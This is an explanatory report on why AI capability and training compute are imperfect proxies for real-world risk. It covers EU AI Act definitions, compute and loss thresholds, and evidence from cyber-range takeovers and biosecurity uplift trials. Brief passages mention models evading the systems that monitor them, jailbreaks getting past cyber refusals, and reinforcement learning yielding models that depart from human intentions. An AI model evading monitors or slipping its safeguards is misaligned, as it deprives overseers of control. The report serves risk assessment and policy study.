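# Model capability and real-world risk: why a less capable AI model can do more harm

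## What capability, risk and impact on fundamental rights mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is what it can do under test conditions. Its risk is the harm likely to follow when people use it. Developers and regulators often estimate risk from capability. This works well for some dangers but badly for many others, because harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and on whom, and on whether anyone catches its mistakes.

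A company might use one of the most powerful language models on the market to summarise meeting notes. A welfare office might use a simple score, a weighted sum of a dozen facts about each claimant, to decide who loses a payment. The language model can write software and prove theorems, and would do far better on almost any test of capability than the score, which can do only one thing and perhaps not very well. But the score is more dangerous, because a bad summary wastes a few minutes of somebody's time and a bad score can leave a family unable to pay its rent.

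Risk also changes when the model stays the same and only its job changes. *The risk of an AI system*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, presents a thought experiment in which one model does three jobs: summarising internal notes, ranking job applicants, and triggering payments in a firm's business software. The main danger is lost time in the first job, discrimination in the second, and financial loss in the third, although the model's benchmark score would be the same in all three.

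### The basic terms

A model is the trained component. It consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. A large language model has billions of them, while the welfare score might have twelve. A system is the product or procedure around the model. For the welfare score, that means the claims database, the cut-off above which payments stop, and the letter that goes out.

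Official texts are vague about where a model ends and a system begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a close equivalent and 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters plus an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses the parameters), and that a system adds further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The boundary can affect who is held legally responsible. In one case they describe, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their system had caused the model to produce the material.

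The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the tasks something can perform and how competently it performs them "in specific conditions". These conditions are usually those of a benchmark, a standard set of scored tasks, and they tend to be favourable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) therefore separates capabilities, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from propensities, what it tends to do in deployment with real prompts and safety mechanisms.

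*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gives evidence against the assumption that a more capable model is automatically more careful. It gives models scenarios about human rights and scores their answers for capability and, separately, for physical and social harm, where a higher harm score means a safer answer. GPT-6.1-sol led all 15 models on capability. Kimi-K2.6 scored 1.06 points lower on capability but almost the same on harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on harm. These scores cover only written answers, not what happens when people act on them.

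The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (*Article 3*, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). Both depend on the deployment context: who uses a system, on whom, for what decision, with what power to act and what chance of correction. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system under its own authority the deployer, which in the example above is the welfare office.

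Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model harmfully. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for abuse. Most of these measures depend on the model running on the developer's own computers. If a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters, modify them, and run the model without the filters.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Because it measures an input to training, it is a less direct indicator of harm than capability is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and its training compute as a "very imperfect" one.

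Fundamental rights are legally protected rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, dignity and a fair hearing. In the EU, the Charter of Fundamental Rights sets them out. An AI system can infringe them without injuring anyone or costing anyone money. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure.

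### Risk as a product of four terms

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how to estimate the risk of an AI system in numbers. They treat capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A capability test can indicate that an ability exists, but how often somebody will use it and how much damage will follow are separate questions. The methods they review estimate how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how large the harm is. They focus on catastrophic misuse and loss of control and exclude algorithmic bias, but they expect some of the method to apply outside that scope.

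For everyday systems it helps to add a term for mistakes that somebody catches in time:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × severity × (1 − share corrected)

Uses are the times the system does its job. The failure rate is the fraction of uses that go wrong, through error or misuse. Severity is the harm from one failure, in whatever unit the analyst picks. The share corrected is the fraction of failures that someone corrects before they cause harm. The figures in the table are invented.

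| Term | System A: meeting summaries | System B: welfare decisions | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Deployer, and the developer through its choice of release |
| Failure rate | 1% | 5% | Developer and deployer together |
| Severity | 1 | 100 | Deployer, through the choice of task |
| Share corrected | 90% | 20% | Deployer |
| Expected harm | 1,000 units | 400,000 units | |

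System B is used a tenth as often as System A, but its expected harm is 400 times as high. This is because its error rate is five times as high, its errors are 100 times as severe, and they are eight times as likely to go uncorrected (80% compared with 10%).

If the welfare office buys a better model and cuts the error rate to 1%, expected harm falls to 80,000, which is still 80 times System A's. If it instead keeps the old model and hires enough caseworkers to catch 90% of the errors before any payment stops, expected harm falls to 50,000. In this example, the caseworkers reduce harm more than the upgrade does. To match System A through accuracy alone, the office would need a model that makes one error in 8,000 decisions.

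The severity figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because there is no common measure for comparing a bad summary with a stopped payment. But the ranking holds even if that figure is quite wrong. With severity set to 1 for both systems, System B still produces 4,000 units, four times as many as System A.

Of the four terms, only the failure rate depends much on the model, and the deployer strongly influences it too. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) compares AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, at three levels of capability. It tests each level with and without engineered context, roughly the instructions and information that developers prepare for an agent. Over about 1,667 turns in each condition, strong agents without engineered context produced defects in 48.98% of turns, while mid-level agents with it produced defects in 0.54%. Strong agents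 with it did about as well as the mid-level ones (14 defects against nine, too small a gap to rank them). Engineered context also cut the weak agents' defect rate from 98.44% to 52.13%, which is still too high for serious use. Agents therefore need a minimum level of capability, but above that level, engineered context made nearly all the difference in this experiment.

EU law already takes account of how an AI system is deployed. Before the European Commission adds a new use to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Article 7 requires it to weigh a set of criteria, which the legal-information service Better Regulation and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduce. These criteria cover matters that a benchmark score would not measure. They include the system's intended purpose, the extent of its use, the intensity of the possible harm and its ability to affect many people. The Commission must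 also consider how far people depend on the outcome, whether they are in a weak position relative to the deployer, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result.

The same formula applies to deliberate misuse if we replace the number of uses with the number of attempts, and the failure rate with the probability that an attempt succeeds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that attackers would have caused without AI. It then adds up the results for all routes. Marginal risk is a related idea with a higher baseline. It counts only the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

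They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1. So two models with identical test results can have different calculated expected harm. The input figures are their own illustrative estimates, and for biological weapons they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

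Another weakness of multiplying averages is that it treats the terms as unrelated. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Half of System B's 5,000 errors might, for example, have a severity of 180 and fall on people who never manage to appeal, while the other half have a severity of 20 and officials correct 40% of them. Average severity would still be 100 and the average share corrected would still be 20%, but expected harm would be 480,000 instead of 400,000. Welfare errors may well follow this pattern, since the people an error hurts most are often least able to contest it.

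A single expected figure also doesn't distinguish many small losses from a remote chance of an enormous one. A thousand losses of one unit and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million units both give an expected loss of 1,000 units. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators who limit the risk of death mostly seem to avoid this problem by setting limits for several combinations of likelihood and severity. A sum of harms doesn't determine whether an authority violated somebody's rights either, because a claimant who never got a fair hearing has a legal complaint however small the total.

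### Three ways a less capable model can be riskier

A less capable model can pose more risk because its errors have more serious consequences, because it is good enough for a harmful purpose, or because it lacks safeguards. These causes are worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a better appeals process helps a welfare claimant harmed by a model's error, but not someone defrauded by a criminal using a model.

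Errors in the welfare score matter more. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights says that systems using logistic regression, an old statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, can discriminate. It warns that simple systems can profoundly affect rights in areas such as public benefits, asylum and policing. It also describes how a modest tool can affect rights without formally deciding anything. For example, asylum officials may use software that assesses a person's language to help establish where that person comes from. This is formally a preparatory step, but if the software is wrong and nobody corrects it, the error can put the right to asylum at risk.

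A harmful use usually requires a particular ability, and ability beyond that may add little. Software that makes fake nude pictures of real people doesn't need to be able to do mathematics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about far larger dangers. It says that some harmful outcomes don't require broad excellence, since several moderate abilities can be enough when someone combines them in a suitable workflow. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also acknowledges that some models below the state of the art may pose large-scale risks. It mentions their reach (the number of people who use them or feel their effects), their scalability, and scaffolding, which is extra software that helps a model perform a task.

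Missing safeguards also change the comparison by affecting how much of a model's ability people can use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that assessors should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning (further training on new data). They can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. On this view, a capability that stays below the danger threshold in a closed product can exceed it once the weights are public, so a weaker open model may be a bigger concern than a stronger closed one.

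An open release is not necessarily the riskier choice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models can warrant different release policies, depending on what substitutes attackers already have, whether the model reaches defenders, and how fast people put it to use.

Capability still matters, because a model cannot help with a task it can't do. Koessler and colleagues call capability a key risk factor and list others they consider crucial: how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

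According to the European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act* (updated October 2026), the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems "according to the risks they pose" and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". A high-risk system is mostly one with a sensitive intended use, such as hiring, welfare or policing. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The most advanced of these models carry extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk tied to their capabilities. (Bengio and colleagues use the same phrase for risks that arise as AI changes behaviour and institutions.) The welfare score, if it counts as an AI system at all, would face rules because of what the office does with it, while the model that summarises the meeting notes would face them because of what it can do, even if people only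 ever used it for summaries.

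## How training compute came to stand for risk

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, and it presumes that a model has those capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Both thresholds measure the size of a training run, not the model's ability or the harm it does. They rest on the reasoning that larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models.

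In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) link training compute to risk through a chain of three correlations. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its prediction error), loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of the correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", even though they defend its use in law.

Heim and Koessler's paper is one of three from 2024 that shaped the debate. In another, Koessler and colleagues compared thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. Sara Hooker questioned compute thresholds in the third, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Heim and Koessler say Hooker doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any threshold may soon be obsolete. They accept that some of these problems are real, but reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds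 and misdescribes the laws that contain them.

### From compute to loss to capability

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one in a hundred gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the tokens in that text.

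Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows. These regularities, called scaling laws, often take roughly this form:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and E is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to past training runs. If b were 0.15, ten times as much compute would remove about 29% of the error above E, and another tenfold increase would remove 29% of what was left. Each improvement takes far more compute than the last, but a developer can forecast the improvement before paying for the compute. Scaling laws summarise past data, though, and Heim and Koessler warn that they are not guaranteed to hold indefinitely.

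The link from loss to capability is less regular. Lower loss usually comes with better performance on practical tasks, but on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on a few of these, even larger models then improved again. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. On a mathematics test that gives credit only for exact answers, scores may stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply, even though the models' answers were getting closer to correct all along.

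More capable models are thought to be riskier for two reasons. First, people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes, and the models themselves could do more damage if they pursued aims their developers never intended. Second, people use them more widely and rely on them more heavily, which increases the number of uses and the severity of each failure in the formula for expected harm.

### Why regulators chose compute anyway

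Compute is one of the few numbers available to a regulator who wants to act before a model's release. The usual estimate for a standard language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations. Developers already calculate compute in advance because large runs cost millions of dollars. An early figure also allows precautions, such as stronger protection against theft of the weights, to begin during training.

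Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also hard to fake. With a fixed training method, using less compute produces a worse model, whereas a developer might be able to lower a particular benchmark score without giving up much real ability. Companies that rent out computing hardware can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Training compute also tracks cost, so thresholds based on it spare small developers. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the hardware time for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. A university group or a small start-up was unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

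They want the threshold to serve only as a first filter. Their rule of thumb is that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the company needs. Some precautions could apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, provided the company can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other laws already use simple measures this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

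Koessler and colleagues give each kind of threshold a different job:

| Threshold | Example | Strength | Weakness | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 operations in training | Easy to measure and to forecast early | Tracks risk poorly | First filter |
| Capability | An ability that calls for stronger security once a model has it | Tracks risk better than compute, and is easier to assess than risk | Does not show how much harm will follow | Main trigger for further safety measures |
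| Risk | A cap on how far a system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given loss | States directly how much danger is acceptable | Estimates are highly unreliable | Guide for setting capability thresholds |

Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Discrimination in hiring, education or public services calls for rules about how AI is used in those areas. Privacy and copyright problems can arise with a general-purpose model of any size.

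The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that compute is crude, since a crude filter is still useful if it catches most of the models that deserve a closer look. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's other point, about thresholds becoming obsolete, because a model that falls below the threshold never gets that closer look. The filter's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how fast the relationship between compute and capability changes, and it has changed quickly.

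### How the links have loosened

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 15 months and take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A model trained two years from now with just under 10^25 operations could match one that needs 3.6 × 10^26 today.

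The cost of reaching a given capability also falls. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, efficiency gains alone would cut the cost of matching its capability to about $2 million two years later. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would lower the cost further, to about $1 million. These figures assume that efficiency improves at the average rate, but the rate for any one capability could be much faster or slower. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the compute required would fall to a ninth in two years.

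Regulators could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but cheaper computing also brings more small companies above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler accept both arguments and say the right direction isn't obvious. The argument for raising it is already part of US politics. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers. He pointed out that leading models are associated with roughly 10^27 operations, about 100 times more.

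But some leading models take less than a tenth of 10^27 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26. A LessWrong forum user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this count includes the later stages of training. A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released that year.

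By contrast, Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate in the database of Epoch AI, a research group, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the 1,102 notable models in that database have no compute figure, and many of those without one are among the newest leading models. Kaplan also says that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. So compute is easy to count for developers and the regulators they have to inform, but much harder for anyone else.

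Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model gains abilities that would otherwise have taken far more computation to learn. The AI Act's recitals count the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which could include generating those outputs. But the much larger amount of computation used to train the stronger model counts toward that model's total instead.

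Loss now predicts capability less well, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pretraining (learning to predict text), the model attempts tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, because later adjustments usually added about 1% to the total. They knew that such adjustments could improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. They also foresaw that pretraining might become less important, but expected the change to be gradual.

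*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which show how large the effect became. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all OpenAI models, have a pretraining loss between about 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137, well below o3.

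Progress across the industry fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public version of the index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The pace changed around April 2024, roughly when reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were spreading. The timing alone doesn't prove that they caused the acceleration, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

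Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Users can add still more by running a model repeatedly. Suppose a model finds a working solution in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent and a program can check the results, a user who runs the model 100 times will find at least one solution 63% of the time. A user with a larger budget can therefore get much more out of the same model, with no change in its training compute.

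A final training run can be a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 operations, at the 2024 price of $70 million, would be less than 1% of that.

### The search for a better yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss itself as the shared measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e^L for a model with loss L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of four. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor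 AI behaviour well enough.

Measuring loss removes the need to infer how well a model predicts from its training compute. If a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same computation, the loss falls but the compute count stays the same. OpenAI also published losses for its own models, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. Pachocki says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge in models with losses below 0.8. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, with safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

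Loss has the opposite problem to compute because it measures pretraining well but doesn't capture later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss may be more informative about recent models than about those from that period. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens.

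Kaplan welcomed the publication and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that a cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is the more capable model. In Kaplan's view, a low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but a model with a higher loss may be just as capable or more so.

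The second is that developers could game the measure. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarises the argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), where a developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse while the model stays just as strong, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Compute is harder to game in this way, because a developer who actually uses less of it gives something up.

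Kaplan's third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen proxy for risk could therefore make models more dangerous without any change in the measured level.

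Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, for instance with the Epoch index. That removes the second link as well, but it brings back an old problem, because benchmarks go out of date as models master them. In 2025 the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, published studies of capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks alongside its work on compute. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, while safety benchmarks measure whether it behaves acceptably.

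It is hard to tell from scores on either kind of test how much more capable one model is than another. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. The step from GPT-4o to o1 is 15.5 points and the step from o1 to o3 is 6.5, but the first improvement wasn't necessarily more than twice as large in practice. This is a smaller problem for a threshold, because a regulator mostly needs to know which models are above it. It matters more if duties are meant to grow in proportion to capability.

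Kaplan would also test directly whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would track AI's share of the work of building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring AI. Both proposals add information that a general capability score leaves out, some of which, such as the quality of monitoring, isn't a property of the model.

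### From capability to risk

Even if somebody solved all of these problems and could state exactly what a model can do, a regulator would still have to judge how much harm to expect from it. That depends partly on the number of attackers, how prepared society is, and, as Heim and Koessler add, whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps criminals break into systems, but it also helps companies fix the flaws first. The balance depends on who gets access and how quickly the companies act.

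Other industries sometimes set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues think AI regulation should move towards such limits, but they consider present risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. The second step requires a model of how a capability leads to harm, including assumptions about attackers, users and defences that cannot be derived from capability tests.

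It isn't clear that more capability means more risk from ordinary failures. More capable models tend to be more accurate and harder to manipulate, so they fail less often. But people also use them more and trust them with more important work. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show which effect is larger. If a new model fails half as often per task as the old one but people give it three times as many tasks, failures rise by 50%.

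## Where capability does govern risk

Some harms cannot happen until a model can do something difficult. A model that cannot break into a well-protected computer network will not do so, even if its user is determined and its developer has added few safeguards. For these harms, a capability test is the right place to start.

This follows from the formula for misuse, because even a million attempts do no harm if the probability that an attempt succeeds is zero. Safeguards work by lowering that probability, so they make no difference when it is already zero. In this report, a capability floor is the level of ability at which a particular harm becomes possible. Ill intent and missing safeguards matter a great deal above the floor but don't matter below it.

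The minimum capability a model needs to help with a harmful task depends on the user. An expert may need help with only one step and a beginner with nearly every step, so the same model can be capable enough to help the expert but not the beginner.

### A long flat stretch, then a steep rise

As capability increases, this kind of harm would stay close to zero for a long way and then climb steeply. One reason is that the most damaging tasks tend to have many steps. If an attack has 32 independent steps and a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is the chance of completing one step, raised to the 32nd power.

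| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% adds about three percentage points to the chance of finishing an attack, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds nearly 70. Finished attacks can therefore seem to appear suddenly, as right answers do on a mathematics test that gives no credit for near misses. With retries, the rise comes at a lower success rate per attempt. If the model can try each step twice, an 80% chance of completing a step becomes 96%, and the chance of finishing the attack goes from 0.08% to 27%.

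Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, have roughly this shape. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes an attack on a simulated, weakly defended company network that happens to have 32 steps. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. An average gain of six steps therefore went with a jump from no takeovers to 30%. (An intruder who gets halfway can still do damage, so the number of takeovers understates what the weaker model could do.)

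Hacking ability also rose quickly. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Mythos Preview failed on a simulated industrial control system, but a later version completed that test in three of ten attempts, according to the news site The Decoder.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

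AISI then built Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier networks for models to find, but it planted none in this one. It gave each model only a goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

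AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

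Scores on shorter tasks changed much less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results for two of the same models on 226 separate hacking challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). The two tests contain different tasks, so the comparison is loose. But an improvement of about two and a half times on separate challenges accompanied a change from no successes to all successes on a complete network, as one would expect if an attack succeeds only when each of its many steps does.

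The conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. The network had automated protection on its machines but no active defenders, human or AI. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that one of the standard Windows protections was off and that the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

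Some of these differences could make a real company easier to break into than Zero Energy was, since real companies have old, forgotten machines and employees who make mistakes. AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. So the test is good evidence that both Astra models can defeat a hardened network that nobody is watching, but it doesn't show how they would do against an alert security team.

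The results also change how much safeguards matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure Astra is much the better protected model. But the 41% of requests that Sol didn't refuse could not have led to a takeover of a network like Zero Energy if Sol was unable to carry one out. The 8.5% that Astra doesn't refuse might. A model can have better safeguards than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because there is now something for the safeguards to hold back. (With open weights, anyone can remove them.)

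### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is more mixed, partly because causing harm with it takes physical work as well as good answers. Models help a great deal with the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

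Most of that advantage disappeared in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet.

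The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a very large benefit, but only weak evidence about whether they provided a small one.

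In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that many people had lacked a workable plan after following bad advice from a model. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choices at a planning stage that needs no laboratory work. According to the notebooks, only 29 people started their last attempt with a workable plan. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the apparent 21%. Hands-on skill may therefore have been a smaller barrier than it seemed, and better models might help more.

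Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If so, the mid-2025 models were below the floor for beginners partly because of their errors, and later models may be closer to it or above it. This is a prediction about what people would achieve, and confirming it would require another laboratory trial.

The newest biosecurity results don't show a sudden jump like the one in cybersecurity. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, places the model far above the typical expert on tests of knowledge but finds no distinct step change from earlier models. Such scores also don't directly estimate real-world risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes Turner's preprint on this gap.

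Trials with beginners also leave out people who already have the skills. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, made public in September 2026, in which Anthropic blocked scientists who were using Claude for biological research it considered risky. For someone with a laboratory and years of training, a model may only need to help with one hard step.

### The case for acting before release

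The capability floor gives regulators a reason to test for dangerous abilities. Four more arguments support prioritizing those tests, even while evidence about real-world harm is incomplete.

Capability does govern the possible size of the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than the whole industry could pay for. US law caps nuclear operators' liability at the largest amount of insurance they can get, but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the damage itself. A company that could never pay for the damage has less financial reason to prevent it, so the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for checks beforehand.

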